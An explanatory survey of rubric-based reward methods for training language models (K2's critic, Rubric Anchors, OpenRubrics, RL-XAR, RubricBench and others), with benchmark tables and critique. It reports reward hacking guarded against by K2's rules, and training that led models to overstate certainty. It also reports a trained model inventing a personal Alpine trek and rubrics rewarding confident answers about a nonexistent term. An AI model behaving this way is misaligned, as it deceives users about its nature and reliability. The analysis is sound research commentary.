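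Moonshot first trained K2 as a critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to each prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing them in pairs. It uses three core rubrics: whether the answer is clear, relevant and concise, whether the conversation is natural, and whether the tone is objective and free of flattery. To prevent reward hacking, Moonshot added two rules that forbid an answer from opening with praise for the question and from explaining why it is a good answer. Moonshot's data team also wrote specific rubrics for some kinds of instruction. The critic may weigh a rubric against its own judgment unless Moonshot has made that rubric mandatory.

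The ranking supplies a reward r for each answer. Instead of using GRPO, Moonshot minimises the following quantity, averaged over the answers to a prompt:

( rᵢ − r̄ − τ log[ π(yᵢ) / π_old(yᵢ) ] )²

Here r̄ is the average reward, π_old(yᵢ) and π(yᵢ) are the probabilities of answer i before and after the update, and τ is a constant that restrains the change. The expression is zero when the probability has changed by a factor of exp((rᵢ − r̄)/τ). If τ were 0.5, an answer with a reward 0.2 above the average should become about 1.5 times as likely. As in GRPO, only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter, so a critic that can rank answers is good enough.

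The three core rubrics and two rules fit on a page, and Moonshot could apply them to any number of prompts, but someone has to add to the data team's rubrics whenever K2 has to learn a new kind of task. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common compromise, in which a developer starts from one general rubric per domain and a model works out the details for each prompt. The book attributes this practice to the cost of generating a separate rubric for every prompt, which remains even when a model writes the rubrics.

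General rubrics leave most of the judging to the critic. Moonshot tries to keep the critic reliable by continuing to train it on tasks with verifiable rewards, and expects the improvement to carry over to tasks without answer keys. This transfer seems plausible for judging an argument, but it's harder to see how practice on mathematics would make a model a better judge of short stories.

In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, based on more than 3,000 votes. The ranking reflects the whole model, so it can't show how much the rubric reward contributed.

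Moonshot also admits that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous, because they reward a single clear answer and penalise disclaimers such as "I might be wrong". The two published rules don't mention disclaimers, so either Moonshot left something out of the published wording or the critic applies the rule against self-assessment too broadly. Either way, this is an example of how a mistake in a seed can spread to every prompt, since a few lines about style may have made K2 overstate its certainty on subjects unrelated to style.

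### Rubrics that people and models write together

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) required much more human work. The team, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, built over 10,000 rubrics. People wrote some, language models wrote others, and people and models developed the rest together over several rounds. Each rubric covers a single prompt, a dataset or a whole type of task.

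Humans probably wrote only a small share of the 10,000 rubrics. For writing under strict constraints, Huang and colleagues had a model generate thousands of rubrics as short programs, starting from a collection of texts. Experts had a larger role in the rubrics for creativity and empathy. They decided which qualities to assess, and annotators then searched the team's data for examples of those qualities. The team used these examples and a set of stock instructions to generate many new tasks, which it paired with the rubrics. One rubric scores an answer's emotional connection with the user, its ideas and its composition, and doesn't mention any particular prompt.

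Huang and colleagues wrote a rubric and then looked for prompts that suited it, an approach they call rubric-first. A new prompt therefore didn't need a new rubric. The drawback is that the policy trains only on tasks that someone already knows how to grade.

The team chose the training examples from a pool of more than 900,000. The base model answered each candidate prompt, a critic scored the answers, and the team kept the prompts with middling scores. Prompts with very high scores leave the model little to learn, and very low scores may indicate a faulty example. About 5,000 examples were enough to train Qwen3-30B-A3B.

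| Test | Before training | After training | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing V3 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| WritingBench | 75.7 | 80.1 | 74.1 |
| Judgemark V2 | 56.2 | 69.2 | 61.3 |
| EQ-Bench3 (emotional intelligence) | 73.4 | 79.6 | 75.6 |
| IFEval | 83.6 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| Collie | 35.8 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| IFScale | 54.7 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Average | 65.3 | 70.5 | 68.1 |

The average rose by 5.2 points and passed that of DeepSeek-V3, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The average gain is 3.9 points without Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing by language models. DeepSeek-V3 still scored slightly higher on all three tests of following instructions (IFEval, Collie and IFScale).

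Huang and colleagues say that training preserved the model's other abilities, and the averages support this. But scores fell by 4.3 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and by 2.7 on GPQA-Diamond. A 4.2-point rise on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with only 30 questions, offset much of these losses in the average.

Their most useful finding for the dispute over who should write rubrics is that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains, whether people or models had written them. The mix of rubrics, their level of detail and the choice of training data mattered more, and the team tested each set of rubrics before using it. The main results are for the whole collection, so they don't separate the contributions of the human, generated and joint rubrics.

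The collection has about two rubrics for every training example, and Huang and colleagues wonder whether using many rubrics with few examples could be a new way to scale training. Results from one model can't establish this. If it is true, developers may not need the enormous number of prompts that the argument for a seed assumes, but they would still need many rubrics, and people would still be slow to write them.

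Huang and colleagues also found that training on one kind of rubric can lower performance on the qualities another kind rewards. A policy trained only on creativity and empathy lost 6.0 points on Collie and 5.9 on IFEval, while one trained only on following instructions lost 2.2 on EQ-Bench3. They therefore trained in two stages, first on strict instructions and then on open-ended tasks. This conflict is a reason to doubt that a single seed could serve every domain, unless someone decides which qualities matter most in each.

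One of their sample answers shows how a carefully written rubric can still miss something basic. The rubric is for plain narrative, with short, simple sentences, restrained emotion and no hint of artificiality. Asked when it had felt most alive, the untrained model replied that it had no personal experiences and offered to help the user think about the question. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, during which its body was "a symphony of ache". Huang and colleagues offer such answers as evidence of a more human style. But the prose isn't plain, and the trek never happened. Under the rubric, a story must feel genuine, but no criterion covers pretending to be a person.

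### Preferences between answers

People often know which answer they prefer without being able to say why. Several newer methods have a language model look at people's choices and write criteria that would explain them.

*OpenRubrics* (2025) builds a collection of rubrics in two steps. First, a model receives a prompt, several answers, and either scores for the answers or a label marking the better one. It writes criteria that should separate the better answers from the worse ones. Then a model judges the same answers with the new rubric, and the rubric stays in the collection only if the verdict agrees with the original label.

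The second step is a weak test when there are only two answers. A rubric that leads the judge to choose at random has a 50% chance of passing, and one that the judge ignores can pass more often. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o agreed with Chatbot Arena users 67.1% of the time without any rubric, so about two thirds of the rubrics it ignored would pass. With more answers per prompt, a useless rubric is less likely to pass by luck. Four answers form six pairs, and a judge choosing at random would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right.

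A single label also fits many explanations. Suppose a user prefers a long answer about chest pain that recommends calling an ambulance to a short one that doesn't. "Recommends emergency care" and "gives a detailed answer" would both explain the choice, so both rubrics pass the check. The label can rule out some criteria, but the model has to generate the criteria first and then guess which of the remaining ones the user had in mind.

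*CDRRM* (2026) adds a step before rubric writing, in which a model profiles the preferred answer and the rejected one separately. A stronger "teacher" model then writes a short rubric that best explains the difference between them. The profiles may help the teacher notice differences it would miss in two long texts. *CDRRM* uses the same kind of check as *OpenRubrics*, so it has the same problem with luck.

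These methods need a labelled pair of answers for each rubric they infer, so the human input at this stage grows with the number of prompts. It stops growing only if a developer uses the inferred rubrics to train a separate model to write rubrics, as *CDRRM* does, and that model can handle prompts for which nobody has compared answers.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes this further. Its method, Rubric-ARM, trains the rubric writer and the judge together from preference labels. The writer sees only the prompt x and produces a rubric r. The judge sees the prompt, two answers y₁ and y₂, and the rubric. It writes out its reasoning c and gives a verdict o. In symbols, the two models are:

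π_r(r | x) and π_j(c, o | x, y₁, y₂, r)

The aim is to make the verdict match the preference label ℓ as often as possible:

maximise P(o = ℓ)

The writer receives a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the right choice, and no one labels the rubrics themselves as good or bad.

Training begins with a warm-up in which both models learn by imitation from synthetic rubrics and examples of judging. Reinforcement learning then updates the two models in turn, because updating them at the same time would make training unstable. Suppose a rubric leads the judge to the right answer 70% of the time. If the judge then changes and the figure drops to 60%, the writer gets a lower reward for the same rubric and may stop producing a good criterion. Keeping one model fixed while the other learns avoids this.

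The resulting writer can produce rubrics for any number of prompts without further labels, but its objective can favor rubrics that reproduce users' biases. If users tend to prefer longer answers, a rubric that asks for "thorough coverage" will predict their choices well, particularly if the judge has learned to score longer answers as more thorough. The writer and judge together then have the same bias as an ordinary preference reward model, even though the criterion sounds reasonable. A person can at least read the criterion and object to it, but they would also need to know how the judge interprets it.

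Much of the input to these methods may not come from humans. Rubric-ARM's warm-up uses data from four public datasets: UltraFeedback, Skywork, Magpie and Synthetic Instruction Following. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and language models wrote both the prompts and the answers in Magpie. *OpenRubrics* describes its check as agreement with human labels, but models produced so many of the labels in popular preference datasets that this description needs checking for each one. Training a rubric writer on GPT-4's ratings extends GPT-4's preferences. That may work, but it would support the case for rubrics written by models.

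Human preferences don't guarantee specific criteria either. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) aims to fit each rubric to its request. Its example rubric, for a report on common network failures, requires the typical symptoms of each failure and practical solutions. It also requires a clear structure, a professional tone and no irrelevant content, criteria that would suit almost any report. No criterion specifies a failure that the report should cover, though a network engineer would presumably have included a few.

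*C2* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write rubrics from binary preferences and compared 80 of them with 80 from the untrained model. The researchers checked for missing constraints, irrelevant criteria and contradictions without knowing which model had written each rubric. They conclude that training produced clear rubrics that keep to the prompt. The number of overly strict rubrics rose from 10 to 15. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the researchers think training caused it by favouring criteria that separate answers. A criterion can separate two answers by demanding something that only one of them happens to contain.

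### Comments on drafts

A comment is more informative than a choice because it identifies what is wrong and where. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns criteria from the comments experts write in the margins of a text. In its research proposal example, the initial rubric had five items, covering missing citations, unscientific tone, overly broad research questions, unexplained theories and vague methods. The system revised it repeatedly, and the version that did best on validation data had nine items, with more precise conditions for when each applies.

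The paper also compares learned rubrics with reference rubrics in six fields. A language model rated how many of the important criteria each learned rubric covered and how well it avoided inappropriate ones. Coverage improved in five fields and stayed level in the sixth, while the rating for avoiding inappropriate criteria fell slightly on average. So the comments seem to have supplied criteria that the first draft lacked, along with a few that don't belong.

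Because a rubric of this kind covers a whole type of document, the experts' work grows with the number of document types. Some of that work may already exist, since supervisors comment on proposals and editors on manuscripts as part of their jobs. A developer with permission to use those comments might not have to commission any. But comments are mostly about problems in the drafts that people happened to submit. An expert who reads ten proposals with sound statistics may never comment on statistics.

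### Finished work by experts

Experts' published work also shows what they consider good. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues use finished work in a simple way, as reference answers, and accept "high-quality proxies" for experts as a source of guidance. Researchers at Meta have tried to learn a standard from expert writing without consulting the experts.

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports an initial test of whether language models recognise good writing. A model wrote a replacement for an abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion that had been removed from a published computer-science paper, and a judge compared the replacement with the original. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges preferred the model-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and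 which judged.

The researchers controlled for order and length. They showed each pair in both orders, in case the judge favoured whichever section came first, and asked the writers to stay within about 15% of the original's length. Without that instruction, the replacements had been two or three times as long.

Ordinary generated rubrics made the preference stronger. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task, the model's section scored higher than the expert's every time. According to Meta, the criteria rewarded breadth and fluent prose and penalised deliberate omissions. This is plausible, because a model asked for the qualities of a good introduction will list many things an introduction could contain, including some that an experienced author would save for later.

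Meta's remedy is called RL-XAR, for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) sets it out as follows:

1. Collect writing by experts, and split each text into a context and its continuation.
2. Have the current model write its own continuation from the same context.
3. Learn to generate rubrics that make the gap between the human and model scores as large as possible, in the human's favour.
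4. Train the model with these rubrics.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the improved model, until the rubric learner can no longer find a gap.

The quantity to maximise in step 3 is the average difference between the two scores:

gap = average of [ score(human text) − score(model text) ]

The researchers compare the procedure to a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to produce fakes while another learns to spot them. In a preliminary test with 52 sections, they learned from eight papers and checked the result on five others. Novaknown reports that the gap on those five papers went from −4.2 to +2.76 over seven revisions of the rubric-writing instructions, and first favoured the experts in the fourth revision. A human input of only eight papers was enough to reverse the graders' preference on papers outside that set.

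But the method assumes that the expert's text is better. The researchers only "expect" the model's version to be worse, and the training then searches for criteria that support this expectation. Some published introductions are dull or badly organised, and the rubric learner still has to find criteria that favour them. It might settle on habits that are typical of human authors but have little to do with quality. The stopping rule is also ambiguous, because a missing gap can mean either that the model now writes as well as the experts or that the learner has failed to find the remaining differences.

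For the main experiment, Meta trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. A larger Qwen model judged the answers during training, and GPT-5.6 judged the final results. The scores below are scaled so that the human text gets 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

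On paper sections, the best version of the trained model scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics. Jason Weston of Meta announced that the team had "solved the AI slop problem" (slop is a common name for bland machine-written text). But the learned rubrics are part of the method being tested, and Meta acknowledges that they may still favour its own model.

The human evidence consists of 38 judgments. In 18 of them, Meta's researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model's section 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and preferred the trained model's 19 times. Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be luck, even in such small samples. The researchers had a stake in the method, although they also knew what their own papers were meant to say. The larger problem is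 that both tests compared the trained model only with the untrained Qwen, so they don't show whether readers would choose the trained model's section over the expert's.

The gains may not be as large for every kind of writing. On Wikipedia articles, the trained model gained only 1.3 points and remained below every other model Meta reported. Meta attributes this partly to the Qwen judge. Another possible reason is that encyclopedia articles depend heavily on facts, which a fairly small model may not know even if it writes well.

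RL-XAR uses a great deal of human work that people had already done for other reasons, so a developer can add another thousand papers without paying anyone to write or grade them. It might also capture standards that experts follow but cannot state, provided those standards are reflected in the text. Much less material is available in therapy or auditing, where good work mostly stays in confidential files.

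## Whether models choose the right criteria

A model chooses the individual criteria in most methods that start from a seed and in all methods that don't. Two well-known experiments seem to disagree about how well models choose them. In *RubricBench*, judges did far worse with rubrics they had written themselves than with rubrics written by people. But when Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on both kinds of rubric, a policy trained on generated rubrics did slightly better.

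### Judging with generated rubrics

*RubricBench*, which appeared in March 2026 and at the ACL conference in July, contains 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already picked the better one. The pairs come from existing datasets and cover general chat, programming, science, instruction following and safety. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote a rubric without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer merged the two rubrics, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

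The main experiment changes only the rubric and keeps the judge and its instructions the same. The figures show how often each judge picked the answer that people preferred, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubrics | Human rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
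| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model tested, scored higher with human rubrics than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own.

The models' failures don't seem to come from applying criteria badly. On a sample of 100 pairs, two people scored 92% with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics Gemini wrote, while Gemini scored 83% and 54%. The people never judged without a rubric, so their own judgment may explain the 92% as much as the criteria do, but the generated rubrics clearly didn't help them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found that strong models are good at checking criteria they are given. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7 out of 100 on research tasks, and GPT-5.4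 scored 89.4 on programming tasks.

In *RubricBench*, the accuracy gap between human and generated rubrics is widest on safety. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, replacing generated rubrics with human ones raised accuracy on the safety pairs from 25.3% to 91.3%. The human rubrics include criteria for when a model should refuse, while the generated ones tend to reward doing what the user asked. But safety accounts for only 7% of the pairs, and without it the gap for this judge would still be about 24 points.

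### Training with generated rubrics

In their smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared a policy trained with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics to policies trained with rubrics by o3-mini. They used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What the policy learned from | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, by imitation | 20.4 |
| Ratings with neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9 |
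| Ratings against a reference answer, without a rubric | 31.7 |
| Generated rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8 |
| Generated rubrics, written with reference answers | 35.9 |

The lead of 1.1 points over the physicians' rubrics is too small to mean much. Gunjal and colleagues report 37.2% elsewhere in the paper for what appears to be the same setup as the last row, so the result can apparently vary by more than that lead. It is safer to call the two a tie, which is still a good result for the generated rubrics. The test criteria came from the same group of physicians as the human training rubrics, which should have favoured the policy trained on the human rubrics.

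As in the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the grader. This could distort the comparison if o3-mini writes criteria that suit the way another OpenAI model judges answers. Physicians didn't check whether the two policies' answers were equally good.

A policy trained with rubrics generated from the prompt alone scored 32.0%, compared with 31.7% for one trained with a judge that saw an expert's reference answer but no rubric. When the judge had neither, the policy scored only 23.9%. A rubric written without a reference answer therefore helped about as much as the reference answer itself, at least with this judge.

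### How both results can hold

Part of the conflict arises because the two studies used different kinds of rubrics. The judges in *RubricBench* wrote theirs from the prompt alone. In the training experiment, the rubrics that matched the physicians' were written with the help of reference answers, which Gunjal and colleagues describe as coming from experts or stronger models. For HealthBench these were presumably the answers that practitioners had approved, so o3-mini only had to turn a good answer into criteria. The policy trained on rubrics written without a reference answer, which are closer to the judges' own, scored 32.0%, also worse than the policy trained on physicians' rubrics.

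The gap is still about 3 points in training but more than 20 in judging. How the pairs were selected explains some of this difference. *RubricBench* keeps a pair only if it is difficult in at least one of three ways. The prompt may contain several requirements, some of them unstated. The worse answer may look better, for example because it is at least one and a half times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. Or the answers may contain reasoning mistakes that don't show in the final result. This is why two judges scored about 40% without a rubric, clearly worse than guessing.

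A policy in training produces many pairs that are easier to rank than those in the benchmark. Suppose that one pair in ten is as misleading as the benchmark pairs, and that human rubrics rank 85% of these correctly and generated rubrics 58%. Suppose also that they rank 88% and 85% of the remaining pairs correctly. Human rubrics would then be right 87.7% of the time overall and generated rubrics 82.3%, so the gap would shrink from 27 points to about 5. The numbers for the ordinary pairs are invented, and misleading answers may not stay this rare if the policy learns that they earn high rewards.

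A judging test by Gunjal and colleagues fits this explanation. They paired practitioner-approved answers from HealthBench with versions they deliberately made worse, and did not select the pairs for misleading appearance. Generated rubrics helped judges of every size pick the better answer, and rubrics based on reference answers helped more than those written without them.

Training results are also hard to predict from judging results. The method in *C2* raised the average accuracy of two judges based on small models by similar amounts, from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu 3 8B. When the researchers used these judges to select preference pairs for training, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 2.7 points higher than with the ordinary judge for Qwen3 and 6.0 points higher for Tulu. They suggest that Qwen3 gained less because its answers were less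 varied, which left a better judge less to choose between.

To settle this, someone would have to collect human and model-generated rubrics for the same prompts, measure how well each rubric ranks the policy's own answers, and then train on both.

### What counts as an invented criterion

*RubricBench* also compares the generated rubrics with the human ones item by item. The best of five generation methods recovered 53.8% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion, and the paper calls these hallucinations.

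This name for them is harsh, because the word usually means a made-up fact, while here it covers anything the annotators left out, including good ideas they didn't have. The reviewer kept only criteria that both annotators supported, so a model would get no credit for a sensible point that only one annotator noticed. The matching is also strict, since a generated criterion counts only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as a human one. People who checked 200 of the matching model's decisions agreed with 79% of them.

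A rubric's length also affects the share of its criteria that match no human criterion. The OpenRubrics method wrote 15.4 criteria per prompt on average. Even if it had found all five criteria of a typical human rubric, once each, about 68% of its list would have matched nothing, close to the reported 72.6%. The method's weakness is that it recovered only 47.5% of the human criteria, despite writing about three times as many.

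Models do less badly on another measure in the same paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to what the user wanted. It put 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones in the lowest category, which is for irrelevant or invented criteria. It also rated 13.7% of the generated criteria and 8.4% of the human ones as both strict and unnecessary. By this measure, models choose worse than people, but most of their criteria are reasonable. However, the rater is also a language model, so it may share the blind spots of the models that wrote the rubrics.

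The five methods all prompt general models, so the comparison leaves out models trained to write rubrics. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, tested one of these, Rubric-ARM, on the same pairs. It trains a rubric writer and a judge together, and scored 48.6% with its own judge and 52.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. The Recursive Rubric Decomposition of Shen and colleagues, which prompts a model repeatedly and filters the results, scored 57.6%. Both fell below the 59.0% that GPT-OSS-120B reached with rubrics it wrote in the ordinary way. These are reruns by researchers who developed a competing method, but they give no sign that training the rubric writer closes the gap.

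Sun and colleagues' reruns also show how much results depend on the setup. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% in their rerun and 40.2% in the original study. They found no general benefit from a judge's own rubrics. Across five judges, accuracy averaged 57.3% with them and 57.4% without. The advantage of human rubrics is much more stable, at 24.1 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

### When the prompt is the problem

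Some of the clearest failures in *RubricBench* involve prompts that no one should take literally. One user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB queries and wants it "to handle all the cases". No reasonable program could do this, because SQL databases and MongoDB don't offer the same operations.

The human rubric requires a good answer to say that covering all cases is unrealistic, state which queries it supports and which it doesn't, and then provide code for the supported ones. The generated rubric treats "all cases" as a requirement. It also requires particular software libraries and a particular program structure, neither of which the user mentioned.

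The first answer provides a partial converter but describes it as complete. The second explains that a complete converter isn't possible and offers a limited one. The human rubric scores the second answer higher, and the generated rubric reverses the ranking. A policy trained on the generated rubric would learn to overstate what its code can do.

The same prompt seems to appear again in the paper's list of mistakes that judges make with human rubrics. There, the first answer doesn't compile, the second compiles but has only comments where the conversion should be, and the judge mistakenly chooses the second. This may be a different pair of answers. If it is the same pair, the paper is inconsistent about which answer is better, and the example is less clear than it seems.

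Another user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to notice the missing rate, ask for it, and avoid a calculation based on a guess. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic but not whether the answer notices the missing rate, so it favours an answer that assumes 3%. The annotators' caution is defensible, but so is the preference many people would have for an answer that says it is assuming 3%, gives the result and offers to redo it with the right rate.

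Gunjal and colleagues publish an example from their science dataset that seems to have a similar fault, though they present it as an ordinary sample and don't comment on the problem. The prompt is a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, with a request for examples of how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. Chemistry has no such term. It is probably a mistake for "emulsifiers", which help liquids such as oil and water to mix.

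One important criterion in o3-mini's rubric is that the answer should explain how immulcifiers could modify solubility and give an example. A reply that the word is unfamiliar, with a question about what the user meant, would fail this criterion, while a confident description of immulcifiers would probably pass.

With the weights from the explicit formula, the criterion is worth 0.7 of 5.3 points, so an otherwise perfect answer that questions the word would score 0.87. GRPO magnifies this small penalty because it divides by the spread of scores within the group. If the other fifteen answers don't question the word and score 1.00, the honest answer's advantage is −3.87, the lowest possible in a group of sixteen. A lenient judge might accept an explanation of emulsifiers, in which case an answer that quietly corrected the word would lose no points.

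The same rubric handles another confusion in the prompt well. The user asks about K_sp values, which describe how far ionic compounds such as salts dissolve, but boric acid isn't ionic. One of o3-mini's criteria mentions this, and another penalises answers that apply K_sp to boric acid directly. So o3-mini could identify a mistaken premise in chemistry, even though it treated a nonsense word as a real topic.

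The reference answer couldn't have prevented this, because a reference answer can only correct a rubric on the points it covers. This one is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene.

### Rubrics that mislead the judge

Shen and colleagues showed that a generated rubric can be worse than none. *C2*, from April 2026, measured how much this depends on the rubric's quality. It used the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The researchers had two 8-billion-parameter models write rubrics, then gave the rubrics to versions of the same models that they had trained as judges.

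Most of the rubrics barely changed the judges' confidence. To see whether the judges were ignoring them, the researchers sampled five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate the quality of each from 1 to 5. They then looked at 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one bad one.

| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | High-quality rubric | Low-quality rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
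| Qwen3 8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

The judges did use the rubrics, and the effects of the good and bad ones largely cancelled out. But GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so the good group was bound to include rubrics that favored the preferred answer. A developer who has to pick rubrics without knowing which answer is better couldn't expect gains this large.

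The remedy in *C2* is to teach the judge when to ignore a rubric. It uses pairs for which the better answer is known, and measures how strongly the judge favours that answer under a rubric r:

m(r) = log P(better answer | r) − log P(worse answer | r)

Let m₀ be the same quantity without a rubric. A rubric is helpful if m(r) is greater than both m₀ and zero, and misleading if it is less than both. Suppose a judge without a rubric gives the better answer a probability of 60%, so that m₀ is 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 75% is helpful (m = 1.10), and one that lowers it to 40% is misleading (m = −0.41). A rubric that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still picks the right answer.

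The writer learns from these labels to produce helpful rubrics, and the judge learns to recognise misleading ones and grade without them. When the mixture of rubrics was changed from 90% good to 90% bad, the accuracy of an ordinary judge based on Qwen3 fell from about 73% to 52%, while that of the *C2* judge fell from about 76% to 70%. The *C2* judge based on Tulu became slightly too likely to reject rubrics, and did a little worse than the ordinary one when most rubrics were good.

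This makes bad rubrics less dangerous, but it also loses some of the benefit of having a rubric. Whenever the judge rejects one, it decides the outcome by its own unstated standards, which no one can read.

### More computation

*RubricBench* found that generating more rubrics, which might supply important criteria that a single rubric misses, did not improve accuracy. When the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Having the model revise its rubric didn't help either. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0%, then 58.6%, then 58.2%.

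By contrast, scores rose when the models used more criteria from the human rubric. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria and 85.3% with eight, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 64.5% to 72.7%. The researchers conclude that extra computation helps only when the rubric is sound.

But the two experiments measure different things. In the first, a model writes more rubrics, each a fresh attempt at the whole task. In the second, the researchers hide part of a finished human rubric, then reveal more until the judge has all or nearly all of it. Accuracy is almost certain to rise, because the judge is getting back information the researchers removed. A fair comparison with sampling 32 generated rubrics would have 32 people each write a rubric for the same prompt, and the later rubrics might add very little too. Alternatively, the researchers could have hidden parts of a generated rubric and revealed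 them in the same way.

The human experiment shows that a few good criteria make a large difference. With two of them, Gemini 3 Flash did almost 18 points better than with any number of generated rubrics.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) goes too far in concluding from these results that no amount of computation when the rubric is written can close the gap, because that depends on what the computation does. A model that rereads the same prompt 32 times gets no new information. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use the extra computation to test criteria against real answers, much as Shen and colleagues do.

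Their method samples five rubrics and measures an "edge" for each criterion:

edge = pass rate among a stronger model's answers − pass rate among a weaker model's answers

The method starts with the rubric that has the highest average edge, adds requirements that seem to be missing, and removes criteria that have an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could satisfy. A second round of adding and removing consistently brought the rubrics closer to the experts'. Across benchmarks that include clinical and professional tasks, the finished rubrics agreed with expert rubrics 9% better than those from the best competing method.

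The benefit extended to training, where a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained with Shen and colleagues' method. So extra computation can produce better criteria, but this gain is over other generated rubrics and doesn't measure how far ahead expert rubrics still are. Tkachenko and colleagues call expert rubrics the gold standard and expect that experts may edit the generated ones.

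### Stronger rubric writers

The other hope is that better models will write better rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics for HealthBench prompts without reference answers and trained a policy on each model's rubrics.

| Rubric writer | Policy's score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 31.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.9 |
| o3-mini | 32.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 32.7 |
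| GPT-4o | 34.2 |

Rubrics from GPT-4o, the strongest writer, gave the best results, but among the other models, the smallest Qwen model beat one more than four times its size. The whole range is 3.1 points, so if repeated runs can differ by a point or more, only GPT-4o's lead stands out. GPT-4o's rubrics, written without reference answers, also came within 0.6 points of the physicians'. This weakens the claim that generated rubrics need reference answers to compete, since a good enough writer may make up for not having them.

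These rubric-writing models are all old by now. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in August on 700 prompts from medicine, finance, law and research, each with an expert's rubric. Eight models answered every prompt. A judge then scored the answers once with the expert's rubric and once with a generated one, and the researchers compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

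| Rubric writer | Correlation with expert ranking | Average rubric length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.18 | 266 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 299 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.37 | 348 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 511 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 647 |
| GenRubric, 4B | 0.43 | 1,199 |
| GenRubric, 14B | 0.46 | 1,266 |

Stronger general models are better at choosing criteria, but even GPT-5.2's rubrics rank answers quite differently from an expert's. This gap is less disappointing if two experts' rubrics would also disagree, which a comparison with a single expert rubric can't show. If agreement between experts were 0.6, for example, the generated rubrics would be closer to the limit than they look.

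The best rubric writers also wrote the longest rubrics. A short rubric gives many answers the same score, which makes it hard to reproduce a detailed ranking. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more criteria rather than better ones.

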